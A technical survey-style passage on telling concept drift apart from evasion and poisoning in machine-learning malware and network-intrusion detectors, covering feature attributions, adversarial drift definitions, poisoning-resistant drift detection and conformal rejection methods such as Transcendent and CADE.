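# Telling concept drift from deliberate manipulation when a security model's explanations look anomalous

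## Malware detectors, feature attributions and the causes of an unusual explanation

A malware detector estimates whether a file is malicious, and a network intrusion detector does the same for traffic between computers. Many detectors of both kinds now use machine learning. They compute a score from measurable properties of the file or traffic, using parameters learned from labelled examples, instead of matching it against a list of known threats. Explanation methods can then report which properties raised or lowered the score for each verdict. Analysts use these reports to check verdicts. Researchers have also proposed tracking the reports over time, because a change in the reasons for the verdicts may show that the model no longer fits current files or traffic.

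A malware detector's explanations can change because developers release new programs, criminals release new malware, or a data-processing tool changes. They can also change because someone alters files or training data to mislead the detector. These cases call for different responses, but their explanations can look alike because of how a detector turns a file into a score.

### From a file or a flow to a score

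*Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (2020), a survey, describes a detector as two functions. Feature extraction turns a file into a list of numbers, the feature vector, and classification turns that vector into a score. Some detectors use the file's raw bytes instead of hand-designed features, but analysts need named features to make sense of an explanation.

*EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public benchmark of more than 3.2 million files, represents each Windows program as a feature vector of 2,568 numbers. These cover the file's size, its entropy (roughly, how random its bytes look), 76 strings or string patterns, its header fields, its digital signature, and 88 kinds of error or warning that can arise when software parses the file. The benchmark's classifier adds up the outputs of many small decision trees and labels a file malicious if the total exceeds a threshold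 the operator picks. At the threshold that raises a false alarm on 1% of benign files, the classifier caught 94.48% of the malicious files in the test set.

Explanations are easiest to follow in a linear detector. The best-known example is *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014), which examined Android apps without running them and collected strings such as requested permissions, system function calls and network addresses. Each of roughly 545,000 strings became a feature with the value 1 if the app contained it and 0 if not. Training gave each feature a weight, and an app's score was the sum of the weights of the features present. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) writes the general form as f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the feature vector, w the weights and b a constant, and a score of zero or more means malware. Researchers still build on Drebin's features, including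 in some of the 2025 work described below.

For network traffic, the unit is usually the flow, which *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sequence of packets that share source and destination address, source and destination port, and protocol. The tool CICFlowMeter summarises each flow in about 80 statistics, a feature set the paper calls the de facto standard in this research. *Comparison of feature extraction tools for network traffic data* (2025) lists duration, number of packets and number of bytes among these statistics, which the tool can calculate separately for each direction.

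### Why operators retrain the models

Training assumes that future data will resemble past data. Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in its relation to the correct label, that makes a trained model less reliable. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. In *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026) reserve it for changes in the behaviours themselves and use "data drift" where only the frequency of known behaviours changes. The wider sense is more useful here because either change can alter a model's explanations.

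How fast a detector decays depends on the time span. *LAMDA* (Haque, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) trained Android detectors on apps from 2013 and 2014 and tested them on later years. The best model's F1 score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that were right, fell from 97% on held-out apps from the same period to 59% on 2016–2017 and 47% on 2018–2025. Results varied widely from year to year, and F1 also depends on the proportion of malware, which varied in this dataset. The miss rate, which does not depend on that proportion, rose from about 2% to 51% and then 64%. False alarms stayed low throughout, so the model failed almost entirely by missing malware.

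Drift has a milder effect over weeks. Joyce and colleagues tested their classifiers on files from the twelve weeks after training and found them resistant to drift over that period. Detection was weaker on 75 malware families (groups of malicious programs with shared code or behaviour) that had at least ten files in the test period and none in training. Their summary measure fell from above 0.99 on the whole test set to 0.90 in this test, but part of that fall must come from the mix of files, because malware made up half of the full test set and under 1% of the files in this test.

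Retraining repairs the damage but requires new labels, which people must produce. *DRMD* (2025) cites estimates that up to 10,000 apps are submitted to Google Play each day, while an average company can manually review about 80 samples a day. One response is to retrain only after a drift alarm. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compared this policy with retraining on a schedule and with never retraining, across 400 experiments. Retraining after an alarm was far more accurate than never retraining and only slightly less accurate than retraining on a schedule. However, an alarm set off by the wrong cause would trigger retraining on data that nobody has checked.

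### Feature attribution

A feature attribution measures how much each input feature raised or lowered the model's score for one input. For a linear model, feature i's attribution is usually its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, which is the formula *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection* (2022) gives for Drebin. Attributions can also reveal what a sample does. In *Explaining Black-box Android Malware Detection* (2018), the most influential features of one malware sample showed that it connected to a suspicious web address and used SMS as a side channel.

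For example, a detector might have three yes/no features and no constant term. Reading SMS messages has weight +1.5, loading code at run time has +1.0, and containing a payment library has −3.0. A positive score means malicious. A file with all three features scores 1.5 + 1.0 − 3.0 = −0.5, so the detector classifies it as benign, and the file's attributions are the three weights.

Models with interactions between features need something more elaborate. SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced, starts from the model's average output, the base value, and reveals the input's features one at a time, recording how far each moves the expected output. The size of each step depends on the order, so SHAP averages over all orders:

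φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over every set of features that excludes i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known. The base value and all the φᵢ add up to the score.

Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, moves in a straight line from a baseline input x′, chosen by the user, to the actual input x. It accumulates the gradient (the sensitivity of the output F to each feature) along the way:

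IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

These attributions add up to the difference between the score at x and the score at the baseline.

For a linear model the gradient is constant, so Integrated Gradients with an all-zero baseline reduces to weight times value. If the features are independent, SHAP gives wᵢ(xᵢ − E[xᵢ]), where E[xᵢ] is the feature's average in a background set, so the attribution depends on the background set. If 30% of the background files contain a payment library, the library's attribution in the example is −3.0 × 0.7 = −2.1. If the background comes from a bank's own devices, where perhaps 90% of files contain the library, its attribution for the same file and model is −0.3.

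The two methods can also disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated Gradients credits the whole change to x₁, the value that limits the minimum, whereas averaging over the orders in which features are added splits the credit equally. Lundberg and Lee proved that their solution is the only one with certain desirable properties, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the proof assumes a rule for how the model values a set of features when the others are absent. A team that changes its explanation method or background data can therefore get different explanations for the same files.

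### What counts as anomalous

An anomalous explanation is an attribution pattern, for one sample or for a period, that differs markedly from those seen on reference data, such as files on which the model performed acceptably. An attribution of −3.0, for example, can be judged unusual only by comparison with the reference attributions.

An analyst can compare one sample's attribution vector with reference vectors, preferably those of files with the same verdict, or compare the distribution of a week's attribution vectors with a reference distribution. The two comparisons can give different results. Suppose that apps with a payment library normally make up 5% of submissions but make up 30% one week. Each app may have a familiar profile, yet the library's average attribution is six times its usual size. Conversely, one very unusual file barely changes the averages of a batch of 45,000, the number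 of Windows files in each week of EMBER2024.

*Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (Alharbi and Syed, 2026) describes a test protocol, with no results yet, that checks single files and whole weeks separately. It flags a file when the detector's score for it fits poorly with a calibration set. It flags a week when statistical tests on features, scores and optionally attributions show a departure from a fixed reference window. With a fixed window, legitimate change accumulates until every week looks odd. Comparing each month with the one before avoids this but can miss gradual change. Michel and colleagues, who measure the stability of features rather than of attributions, therefore combine the distance from a fixed reference with the distance from the previous month.

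Ordinary turnover in a detector's most important features can be large. Haque and colleagues compared the top 100 SHAP features of consecutive months and found a Jaccard distance (one minus the share of features in either list that appear in both) close to 0.9 for most of the period, which means that successive lists shared only about 18 features. Some of this may be noise, since the method estimates SHAP values by sampling and the team used 100 test samples a month. Alharbi and Syed relay a caution from another study that such sampling can itself make SHAP look unstable. On an older Android dataset, the same comparison gave lower distances that declined over time. An alarm threshold suited to one stream of files could therefore trigger constantly on another.

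A period of anomalous explanations does not necessarily mean that the model is failing. *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?* (2026) notes that the researchers who formalised explanation shift said that detecting it does not predict a loss of performance.

### The possible causes

Haque and colleagues attribute drifting explanations to retraining, data shifts or adversarial influence. "Data shifts" is too coarse a category for diagnosis because it covers at least three different events.

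New benign software is legitimate software or network behaviour that differs from the training data. It appears as developers add functions and networks acquire new services, with no attacker involved.

In *CADE*, a system for detecting and explaining drifting samples, Yang, Guo and colleagues distinguish new-class drift from in-class evolution. A drifting sample is a single input that lies far from everything in the training data. In new-class drift, the sample belongs to a class absent from training, such as a new malware family, while in-class evolution involves changed members of a known class. Malware families differ greatly in how much they evolve. Among ten that Haque and colleagues could follow across most of their study period, several kept stable features for years, while one, umpay, changed abruptly around 2017–2018.

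A pipeline fault is an error in collecting, parsing or labelling data that changes the numbers even though the files or traffic have not changed. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports duplicated features, wrongly constructed flows and incoherent timestamps in widely used datasets built with CICFlowMeter, and *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that such errors substantially change measured detection performance. A correction can have the same effect. According to *ConCap* (2025), CICFlowMeter received over 30 code changes in about two years, which fixed, altered or added features. A detector trained on the old version's output and then given the new version's would show drift even if the traffic had not changed.

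Manipulation is a change that someone makes to alter the detector's output or its training. Evasion manipulates an input so that a trained detector misclassifies it. Poisoning manipulates the training data and can create a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes the model give the attacker's chosen verdict whenever it appears in an input.

In the linear formula, new software, new families, evolution and evasion all affect the values xᵢ. A pipeline fault changes the values recorded for an unchanged file. Poisoning and honest retraining both change the weights, so either can change the explanation of an old file.

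The literature does not always distinguish drift from manipulation. Haque and colleagues count the adaptive strategies of malware authors among the main sources of concept drift, and *DRMD* describes drift as partly the result of malware imitating benign apps. That is reasonable when the aim is to maintain accuracy. But a change in a known family is in-class evolution if the malware's author wanted a new function, and evasion if the author wanted a lower detection score. The same edit may serve either purpose, and no feature records which one the author had.

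### Three files with one explanation

Suppose the three-feature detector's reference set consists mainly of the two kinds of file in the first rows below.

| File | Reads SMS | Loads code at run time | Payment library | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-stealing malware (reference) | +1.5 | +1.0 | 0 | +2.5 |
| Shopping app (reference) | 0 | 0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| New file | +1.5 | +1.0 | −3.0 | −0.5 |

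The detector classifies the new file as benign, but the file's attribution profile is unlike those of the benign files in the reference set. Two features push the score strongly towards malware, but one other feature's larger contribution towards benign outweighs them.

An unusual explanation could come from a new banking app that reads SMS messages to pick up one-time passcodes, loads some of its modules at run time and takes payments. In that case, the detector's verdict is right, and the explanation is unusual because the benign software is new.

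The app could equally belong to a new malware family that repackages genuine banking apps. The payment library is there because the host app contained it, and the added code reads SMS messages to steal passcodes. The malware's writers wanted to fool victims and may never have thought about a detector. In that case, the detector's verdict is wrong because of new-class drift.

It could also be the SMS-stealing malware from the first row, whose author added a payment library only to lower the score from +2.5 to −0.5. The verdict is again wrong, and the cause is evasion.

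All three files have the feature vector (1, 1, 1). With the model and reference data fixed, the score depends only on that vector, and so do weight times value, exact SHAP values and Integrated Gradients. Switching explanation methods would change the attributions of all three files in the same way. Telling the files apart requires evidence from outside the vector, and which evidence could do so is a theoretical question.

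Real detectors record far more than three features, so exact collisions are rarer, and a network address or a signature might well distinguish the banking app from its imitators. But analysts seldom read the whole vector. Drebin kept only the few largest weights that pushed an app towards the malicious side and turned them into sentences for the user. For all three files here, that procedure would list SMS access and run-time code loading but omit the payment library, the one feature that decided the classification.

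## Theory: what separates drift from manipulation, and what an explanation cannot show

The banking app, the repackaged malware and the disguised SMS stealer in the three-feature example differ in their authors' intent, which no detector measures. A definition of manipulation in observable terms therefore has to rely on which files change, what the change responds to and what it achieves. Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, define adversarial drift by three such criteria. Only samples of the malicious class change. The change depends on the deployed classifier, because the adversary studies it before trying to evade it. The change also aims to subvert that classifier, so it matters only if the classifier's performance falls.

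This works well as a definition of evasion over time, but it is harder to use as a test because a defender has only files, scores and a few labels.

### Change confined to the malicious class

A defender can look for this mark by comparing new files with older files of the same class, benign or malicious. The comparison needs correct labels, which evasion corrupts. The disguised SMS stealer scores −0.5, so a defender who sorts files by the detector's own verdicts will put it among the benign apps. Until an analyst or some other check corrects the label, the defender will wrongly conclude that benign software has changed.

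Even with perfect labels, the mark rules out little. According to *ADAPT* (2025), both benign and malicious changes cause drift in malware detection, but the evolving behaviour of malware is the main driver. Much ordinary drift therefore changes the malicious class too. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists new functions, obfuscation (disguising code so that it is harder to read or match) and adaptation to new environments as the main sources of drift. A family that changes for any of these reasons can show the mark. Obfuscation is especially hard to interpret because a malware author may use it against human analysts, signature scanners or a learned model, and the resulting file may be the same in each case.

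A change in benign software also does not rule out manipulation of the same month's malware, because both can change at once. The mark applies only to evasion, since someone who poisons training data can tamper with examples of either class.

### Dependence on the deployed model

*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) separates exogenous shifts, which arise from causes outside the model, from endogenous shifts, which the model's deployment causes. For a defender, the question is whether the files would have changed in the same way if a different model had been in use. Researchers have tried two ways of answering it.

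Sethi and Kantardzic ranked the features by how well each separated the classes, assigned them alternately to two groups, and trained a model on each group. One model answers users and the other stays hidden. An adversary who can only submit samples and read the answers learns about the visible model but not the hidden one. Samples adapted to the visible model should therefore fool it but still look partly malicious to the hidden model. The system tracks how often the two models disagree and raises an alarm when the rate moves more than three standard deviations from its level in training. It then requests labels for the next few hundred samples and retrains only if accuracy has dropped.

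Sethi and Kantardzic simulated attacks on four datasets covering synthetic data, mouse movements of people and bots, phishing pages, and digit recognition. Over a stream with one attack starting halfway through, a model without updates averaged 69–74% accuracy. The two-model system averaged 91–97% when it redistributed the features at each retraining, with labels for 2.5% of the samples. An older method, which monitors samples near the decision boundary, missed the attack on all four datasets.

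However, the legitimate samples came from one fixed pool throughout, so the experiment could not show whether new benign software would raise the same alarm. It probably would, since two models with different features can disagree about any unfamiliar program. The labels do not settle the question, because they confirm a loss of accuracy whatever its cause. A more specific sign of manipulation would be a change concentrated in the features that the visible model uses, because someone adapting to that model has a reason to alter those features in particular, while developers of new software do not. Sethi and Kantardzic did not test for this.

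The other approach is to vary the predictions and watch the response. In *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) call drift performative if a model's predictions cause it, and intrinsic otherwise. For a fixed period, their system ignores the usual model and divides the range of a feature into regions. It predicts class 1 for every input in some regions and class 0 for the rest, then swaps the two. If inputs in a region become more or less common depending on the class predicted for them, the predictions are influencing the stream. A statistical test compares the changes that followed correct predictions with those that followed incorrect ones.

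In simulated streams of 100,000 inputs, the test gave a false alarm in at most 20% of runs where the predictions did not influence the data. Unrelated drift had little effect on the test unless sudden changes came faster than the swaps. ADWIN, an ordinary drift detector, also reacted to performative drift when the deployed model was causing it, but could not tell it from intrinsic drift. On two real datasets with artificial feedback added, the test detected all but the weakest effects almost perfectly. On credit-card data, where only 0.172% of records belonged to the rarer class, it failed at every strength. That is a serious weakness if the test is used with a detector that receives mostly benign files.

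The test also requires the operator to misclassify some inputs on purpose, which for a malware detector means letting malware through or blocking good software. It has to run early, because once the inputs have settled into a stable response to a model, there is no further drift to detect.

Both methods assume an adversary who responds to this particular model, but malware authors often respond to other detectors. An earlier study, which *Trident* (2026) cites, found that they submit early versions to public tools such as VirusTotal (a service that checks a file with many scanners at once), read the results, and revise the code until nothing detects it. This is manipulation, but if the defender's model is not among those scanners, altering its answers will not change what the malware authors do, and their changes will not favour its visible features. A defender who took this lack of dependence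 on the model as a sign of innocent drift would be wrong. The damage may be greater if the defender takes training labels from the same scanners, because a file that none of them detects then enters the training data as benign.

A change can also depend on the deployed model without being malicious. If a detector wrongly blocks a company's program, the company may rebuild the program until the detector stops flagging it. This is literally manipulation, because the company is responding to the model to get a different verdict, but the new verdict is correct.

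### The aim of subverting the model

Nobody can observe intent directly. Sethi and Kantardzic in effect use one of its consequences instead, the fall in the model's performance, which a defender can measure once labels arrive. A defender could also check whether missed malware has gained features that push its score towards benign.

Ordinary drift can reduce a model's accuracy just as manipulation can. The Android model that Haque and colleagues tested came to miss most malware, but no malware author can have targeted it, because the researchers built it for the study from apps already collected. Some malware authors may well have targeted the scanners of their day. A failed evasion attempt doesn't change accuracy, so a definition based on consequences would not count it as manipulation, even though its author had the same aim as a successful one and may try again.

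A change that lowers the score and serves no other purpose is better evidence of deliberate manipulation. If nothing in the SMS stealer calls the payment library, it is hard to see what the library is for other than lowering the score. But legitimate programs also contain code they never use.

The table below applies the three marks to the cases so far, assuming the defender has correct labels and some way to test for dependence.

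| Cause | Only malicious files change | Change depends on this model | Accuracy falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| New benign software | No | No | Sometimes |
| New malware family, made without regard to detectors | Yes | No | Often |
| Malware tuned to this model | Yes | Yes | If the tuning works |
| Malware tuned to many public scanners | Yes | No, or only indirectly | Often |
| Legitimate program rebuilt to stop a false alarm | No | Yes | No |

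Of the marks in the table, only dependence separates a new malware family from malware tuned to the defender's model, and none reliably separates it from malware tuned to public scanners.

### Noise, valid drift and false drift

Besides evading a model that keeps learning from incoming data, an attacker can feed it examples that imitate drift, so that it adapts to a change that isn't real. *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (Korycki and Krawczyk, 2020) extended the idea of adversarial drift to this case.

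Adversarial drift is distinct from noise and from valid drift. Noise consists of wrongly measured features or mistaken labels, with no underlying pattern or intent. Valid drift is a real change in the source of the data, which the model ought to follow. In adversarial drift, a malicious party designs data to damage the classifier while avoiding easy detection.

Korycki and Krawczyk then divide adversarial drift by the form the poisoning takes. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker inserts single examples with altered labels or feature values. These do not set off a false drift alarm, but they can slow or distort the model's adaptation to a real change. Noise or outlier filters may catch them when they are few. In concept-based poisoning, the inserted examples form a coherent group that resembles a genuine new population. Outlier filters miss such a group because its members look normal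 beside one another. The group can trigger a false alarm, and if it arrives during a real change, it can mislead the adaptation or cancel it. Both forms can also use up the labelling budget, because experts spend time on planted examples even when they identify them correctly.

To tell valid drift from adversarial drift, Korycki and Krawczyk suggest that valid drift should become steadily more common as the stream progresses, while attacks tend to come and go and make up a small part of the data. Both assumptions can fail. A legitimate program may be popular for only one tax season, and a patient attacker may keep an attack going. Korycki and Krawczyk also point out that an example that looks adversarial at one moment may become valid data after a real change.

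### A drift detector that resists poisoning

The detector is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns to compress its inputs and rebuild them. It has a layer for the features, a hidden layer no larger than the feature layer, and a layer for the class label. It processes labelled examples in batches of 25 to 100.

1. The network receives an example's features and label, computes the hidden layer, and rebuilds the features and label from it. The reconstruction error is R = √[Σᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σₖ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²], where x̃ and ỹ are the rebuilt values. Familiar examples give small errors. The detector averages the errors over the batch.
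2. It fits a straight line to the averages of recent batches, over a window that adjusts its own length, and takes the slope as the current trend.
3. It applies a Granger causality test, which checks whether one series helps to predict another, to the trends of successive batches. If the earlier trend helps to predict the later one, the detector assumes that nothing has changed. Otherwise it signals drift, and the separate classifier that does the actual sorting adapts.
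4. The network trains on the new batch, so that its record of what is normal stays current.

Two safeguards protect the last step from poisoned examples, which could corrupt it. One reduces the weight of examples whose loss (the size of the model's error on them) is extreme for the batch. The other changes the network's energy function, which determines the probability the network assigns to each state. It adds a Gaussian model of noise and a binary gate gᵢ for each feature i, through the term ½Σᵢ gᵢ(vᵢ − ṽᵢ)², where vᵢ is the feature's clean value and ṽᵢ its noisy counterpart. When a value looks like noise, its gate is set to 0 and the value no longer influences training.

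Both safeguards respond to how unusual a value is. They don't use any information about who produced it or why, so they treat a legitimate but very unusual new program the same as a planted example.

Korycki and Krawczyk tested the detector on twelve data streams, six artificial and six real, each with 1 million to 9.6 million examples. Two of the real streams were security data, one of network-intrusion records and the other of traffic from botnets of household devices. The researchers imitated instance-based poisoning by giving 5% to 25% of examples a random wrong label, and concept-based poisoning by inserting 10 to 100 artificial groups of 250 examples each. They compared the detector with five established drift detectors and used all six with the same type of classifier.

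They define their summary score, Relative Loss of Robustness, as (M₀ − Mₗ)/M₀, where M₀ is performance on the clean stream and Mₗ is performance at poisoning level l. A lower score is better under that formula, yet they treat higher scores as better, so the published numbers seem to measure how much performance remained after poisoning. Their accuracy curves fit this reading, since the new detector's accuracy did not drop sharply on any stream, even with a quarter of the labels wrong.

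On this reading, the new detector came first on all twelve streams under both kinds of poisoning. With wrong labels it scored 0.83 on the intrusion stream and 0.95 on the botnet stream, against 0.69 and 0.87 for the best rival. The gap was wider with false concepts, where it scored 0.76 and 0.90 against 0.47 and 0.74. When only 5% to 30% of examples had labels, it scored 0.68 on the intrusion stream with false concepts, and the best rival scored 0.28. Its two safeguards, down-weighting extreme examples and noise gates, account for most of the gain. In a comparison that pooled fully and sparsely labelled data, removing both cut the score on the intrusion stream from 0.72 to 0.26. Down-weighting helped more against wrong labels, and the gates more against false concepts.

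These results show that a classifier can keep learning while some of its data are bad, but they provide little evidence that the method can recognise an attacker. Random label errors are noise under Korycki and Krawczyk's own taxonomy, and the artificial groups were not designed against the classifier under test. The detector outputs only whether drift has occurred, and the scores measure the classifier's accuracy, not how often the detector correctly ignored a false drift or followed a real one.

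### Why one explanation cannot reveal intent

The three files in the example had identical explanations because an attribution is a function of the model f, the feature vector x, and the baseline or background data B, or φ = Φ(f, x, B). In terms of probability, with C standing for the cause:

P(C | x, φ, f, B) = P(C | x, f, B)

An analyst who already has the vector, the model and the background data learns nothing more about the cause from the attribution. Methods that estimate SHAP values by sampling may give two identical files slightly different numbers, but the difference is random.

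Explanations can still be useful, because the vector itself may be informative. If attackers produce a certain combination of features far more often than honest developers do, that combination is evidence, and an attribution can help an analyst find it among thousands of features. The strength of the evidence also depends on the base rate, meaning how common each cause is to begin with.

The argument is strongest when two programs have identical feature vectors, and richer features make that less common. A detector that also recorded which parts of the program call the payment library might give the repackaged app and the disguised stealer different vectors, and therefore different explanations. Additional features can recover information that extraction discarded, but not information that was never in the file, such as the author's reason for an edit.

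The same formula also lets defenders separate some causes by re-running stored files, without guessing at intent. If a file's feature vector changes, that points to the extraction pipeline. If the vector stays the same but its attribution moves by more than sampling error, that points to the model or the background data, and the defender can then examine what went into the last update.

Research on backdoors in image classifiers found a similar limit. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, a planted trigger is indistinguishable from a natural feature. They added hats to some training pictures of cats, leaving the labels correct, and the resulting model was more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared. In the same dataset, an ordinary tennis ball already worked as a trigger without any tampering. *Backdoor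 Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) had reported that counterparts of most planted triggers are widespread in models trained on clean data.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every backdoor defence rests on an assumption. They assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They define a feature's strength as g(k + 1) − g(k), where g(k) is the model's average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains k such examples. Their algorithm flags the training examples that carry the strongest feature, and it worked against a range of standard attacks on images. The assumption could easily be wrong for malware data, because a payment library might have a very strong effect on the verdict without anyone having planted it.

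An older test, *EX-RAY* (2021), instead compares the internal features that a suspected trigger changes with those that ordinarily distinguish the two classes. It treats a large overlap as a sign that the trigger is natural, so a planted trigger that resembled the ordinary difference between the classes would also pass as natural.

### Evidence from outside the explanation

Provenance, meaning where a file came from and who vouches for it, is often the quickest evidence to check. A bank's new app should arrive through the bank's usual release channel, with a signature the bank has used before. Neither malicious file in the example would normally have both, so provenance can distinguish the banking app from the repackaged malware and the disguised stealer, but it can't distinguish those two from each other.

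Running the files in isolation may show that one of them sends passcodes to an unknown server, which establishes that it is malicious. To tell whether its author was also trying to fool a detector, an analyst has to check what the payment library does. The library still takes payments in the repackaged app, because victims would notice if it did not, but it may do nothing in the disguised stealer. A test run that shows no malicious behavior is weaker evidence, since a program can behave differently on a victim's phone.

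*Trident* describes malware authors who tune their files against public scanners. Timing can expose them, because the tuning should leave a run of nearly identical files in a scanner's records, each with fewer detections than the one before. Ordinary development also produces many similar versions, but there is no obvious reason for detections to fall with each one. A defender who has only the final version cannot use this evidence.

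### Comparing many samples over time

The argument from identical vectors applies to one file at a time and weakens when a defender can follow many files across several model updates. Suppose the defender retrains the three-feature detector in March, adding a map component as a fourth feature. The payment library's weight shrinks from −3.0 to −0.5, and the map component gets −2.8. SMS stealers carried payment libraries in February and carry map components in April. Any one of these files might be a repackaged app, but as a group they changed components in line with the model's new weights.

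Changing fashions among app developers could produce the same sequence, so the defender needs a comparison group. An operator can get one by giving the new model to only some customers at first, which avoids the deliberate errors that Gower-Winter and colleagues require. If the malware reaching those customers switches to map components while the malware reaching everyone else keeps its payment libraries, fashion is a poor explanation. The comparison works only if attackers treat the two groups separately. Malware tuned against public scanners would show no such split, and its changes might coincide with the scanners' updates instead.

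Comparisons over time can also miss some changes entirely, as Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) proved for common drift tests in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection*.

When the comparison does succeed, it gives evidence only about the group. It can show that most of April's SMS stealers were designed in response to the detector, but not whether a particular file among them is a repackaged map app whose author never thought about detectors.

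## Controlled experiments on detecting, rejecting and explaining drifting samples

A defender who cannot tell why a file is unusual can still decline to act on the detector's verdict, and most drift experiments start from that option. Researchers measure how far an incoming sample lies from the training data, and some systems also identify the features responsible. Whoever examines the sample next has to decide whether it is new software or an attack, with the drift score and perhaps a list of features as evidence, so it matters what the score and the features measure.

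### Withholding a verdict

Rejection means withholding the model's verdict on a sample and passing the sample to a person or another check. Yang and colleagues explain that the classifier's own probability for its answer is a misleading guide to which verdicts to withhold when a family is new. A neural network's class probabilities add up to 1 over the classes it knows, so they show only which known class fits best. A sample from an unknown family may fit none of these classes and still receive a probability close to 1 for one of them.

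Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Transcend* to compare a sample with earlier members of its predicted class. Barbero, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020) worked out the theory behind the method in *Transcending Transcend* and released a faster version, Transcendent.

Both versions need a nonconformity measure, which is a function that returns a larger number the less a sample resembles a set of earlier samples. In a random forest, where many decision trees vote, this can be the share of trees that vote for another class. In a linear detector it can be closeness to the decision boundary, because the files that the model finds typical of a class tend to lie far from it. The p-value then ranks the new sample among known members of the class:

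p = (number of α in S with α ≥ α*) / |S|

α* is the nonconformity of the new sample, and S contains the nonconformity of each earlier member. A p-value of 0.02 means that 2% of known members fit their class at least as badly as the new sample.

For the three-feature detector, a file's nonconformity to the benign class can be its score, and its nonconformity to malware can be the negative of that score. The operator has set aside 100 files known to be benign and 100 known to be malicious for calibration. The new file, which could be a banking app, repackaged malware or a disguised SMS stealer, scored −0.5. If 8 of the benign calibration files scored −0.5 or higher and 3 of the malicious ones scored −0.5 or lower, the new file's p-value is 0.08 for the benign class and 0.03 for malware.

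Credibility is the p-value for the class that the detector predicted, here 0.08. Confidence is 1 minus the largest p-value among the other classes, here 0.97. The file therefore fits the benign class better than the malware class, but it fits neither well. If the operator rejects benign verdicts with a credibility below 0.10, the system withholds this verdict, and it does so for all three possible files because they share a feature vector.

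Barbero and colleagues interpret low credibility using conformal prediction, the statistical theory that supplies the p-values. A conformal predictor outputs a set of labels that contains the correct one at a guaranteed rate, provided that new samples come from the same source as old ones and belong to a class seen in training. At an error level of 0.08 or above, the example file's set would be empty, although every file must have some label. Transcendent treats that contradiction as a sign that one of the two conditions has failed. Either a new class or a changed source would produce it, and credibility can't be used to tell them apart. It can also arise by chance, since by construction roughly one in ten ordinary benign files would fall below a threshold of 0.10 without any drift.

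The method can also fail by accepting a wrong verdict. A new malware family that carries the payment library, reads no SMS messages and loads no code at run time would score −3.0. Its credibility would match that of the shopping apps, so the system would accept the benign verdict. Barbero and colleagues describe the general case, in which a new family looks benign in the chosen features and the classifier misclassifies it even though the distribution of features has not moved.

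### Choosing thresholds and paying for rejections

Each class gets its own threshold. The operator computes p-values for labelled calibration samples and looks for cut-offs that separate correct verdicts from wrong ones. A crude rule is to set each threshold at the first quartile of the correct verdicts' p-values. Barbero and colleagues search for the thresholds that give the best F1 on the verdicts the system keeps, subject to a limit on how many it rejects. Without that limit, an operator could get a high F1 by keeping only a few easy cases. They try random combinations of thresholds because an exhaustive grid grows exponentially with the number of classes.

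The 2017 method was also slow because it retrained the classifier once for every training sample to compute that sample's p-value. Barbero and colleagues estimate that this would have taken 1.9 years of processor time in their experiment. Holding samples out in batches cut this to 46.1 hours. A single split into training and calibration data took 11.5 hours, but its results depend on how the data happens to be split. A third variant, which trains one model per fold of the data and accepts a verdict only if most of the models accept it, took 36.6 hours.

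The main test of Transcendent used 232,848 benign and 26,387 malicious Android apps from January 2014 to December 2018. The researchers trained and calibrated on the 2014 apps and tested month by month on the rest, with Drebin as the underlying detector. They report that Transcendent outperformed earlier rejection methods and also worked on Windows programs and PDF files.

They chose thresholds that rejected fewer than 15% of samples during calibration. That limit applies only to the 2014 data. As apps drift, more of them fall below the fixed thresholds, so the rejected share can climb in the months when rejection is most needed. Even a 15% rejection rate would quarantine 1,500 files from a stream of 10,000 a day, while the average company in the estimate quoted earlier can label about 80.

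The 2017 evaluation by Jordaney and colleagues made drift too easy to detect because it joined two Android collections, Drebin and Marvin, and treated the change from one to the other as drift. Barbero and colleagues measured the difference between training and test malware with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and has no upper limit. It was 696.66 in the joined data and averaged 189.55 in their own five-year sample. A detector that flags a change of dataset may be responding to differences in how two teams collected their apps, which is closer to a pipeline fault than to anything malware authors did.

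### CADE: learning what counts as far

The quality of a p-value depends on the nonconformity measure used to compute it. Android detectors may use more than a thousand features, most of them zero for any given app, and plain distances between such vectors are not very informative. CADE therefore uses the labels in the training data to learn its own distance.

It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then rebuilds the input from them. For the Android data, Yang and colleagues compressed 1,340 features to 7 numbers, and for network flows 83 features to 3. They trained the network to minimise

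E‖x − x̂‖² + λ E[(1 − yᵢⱼ) dᵢⱼ² + yᵢⱼ max(0, m − dᵢⱼ)²]

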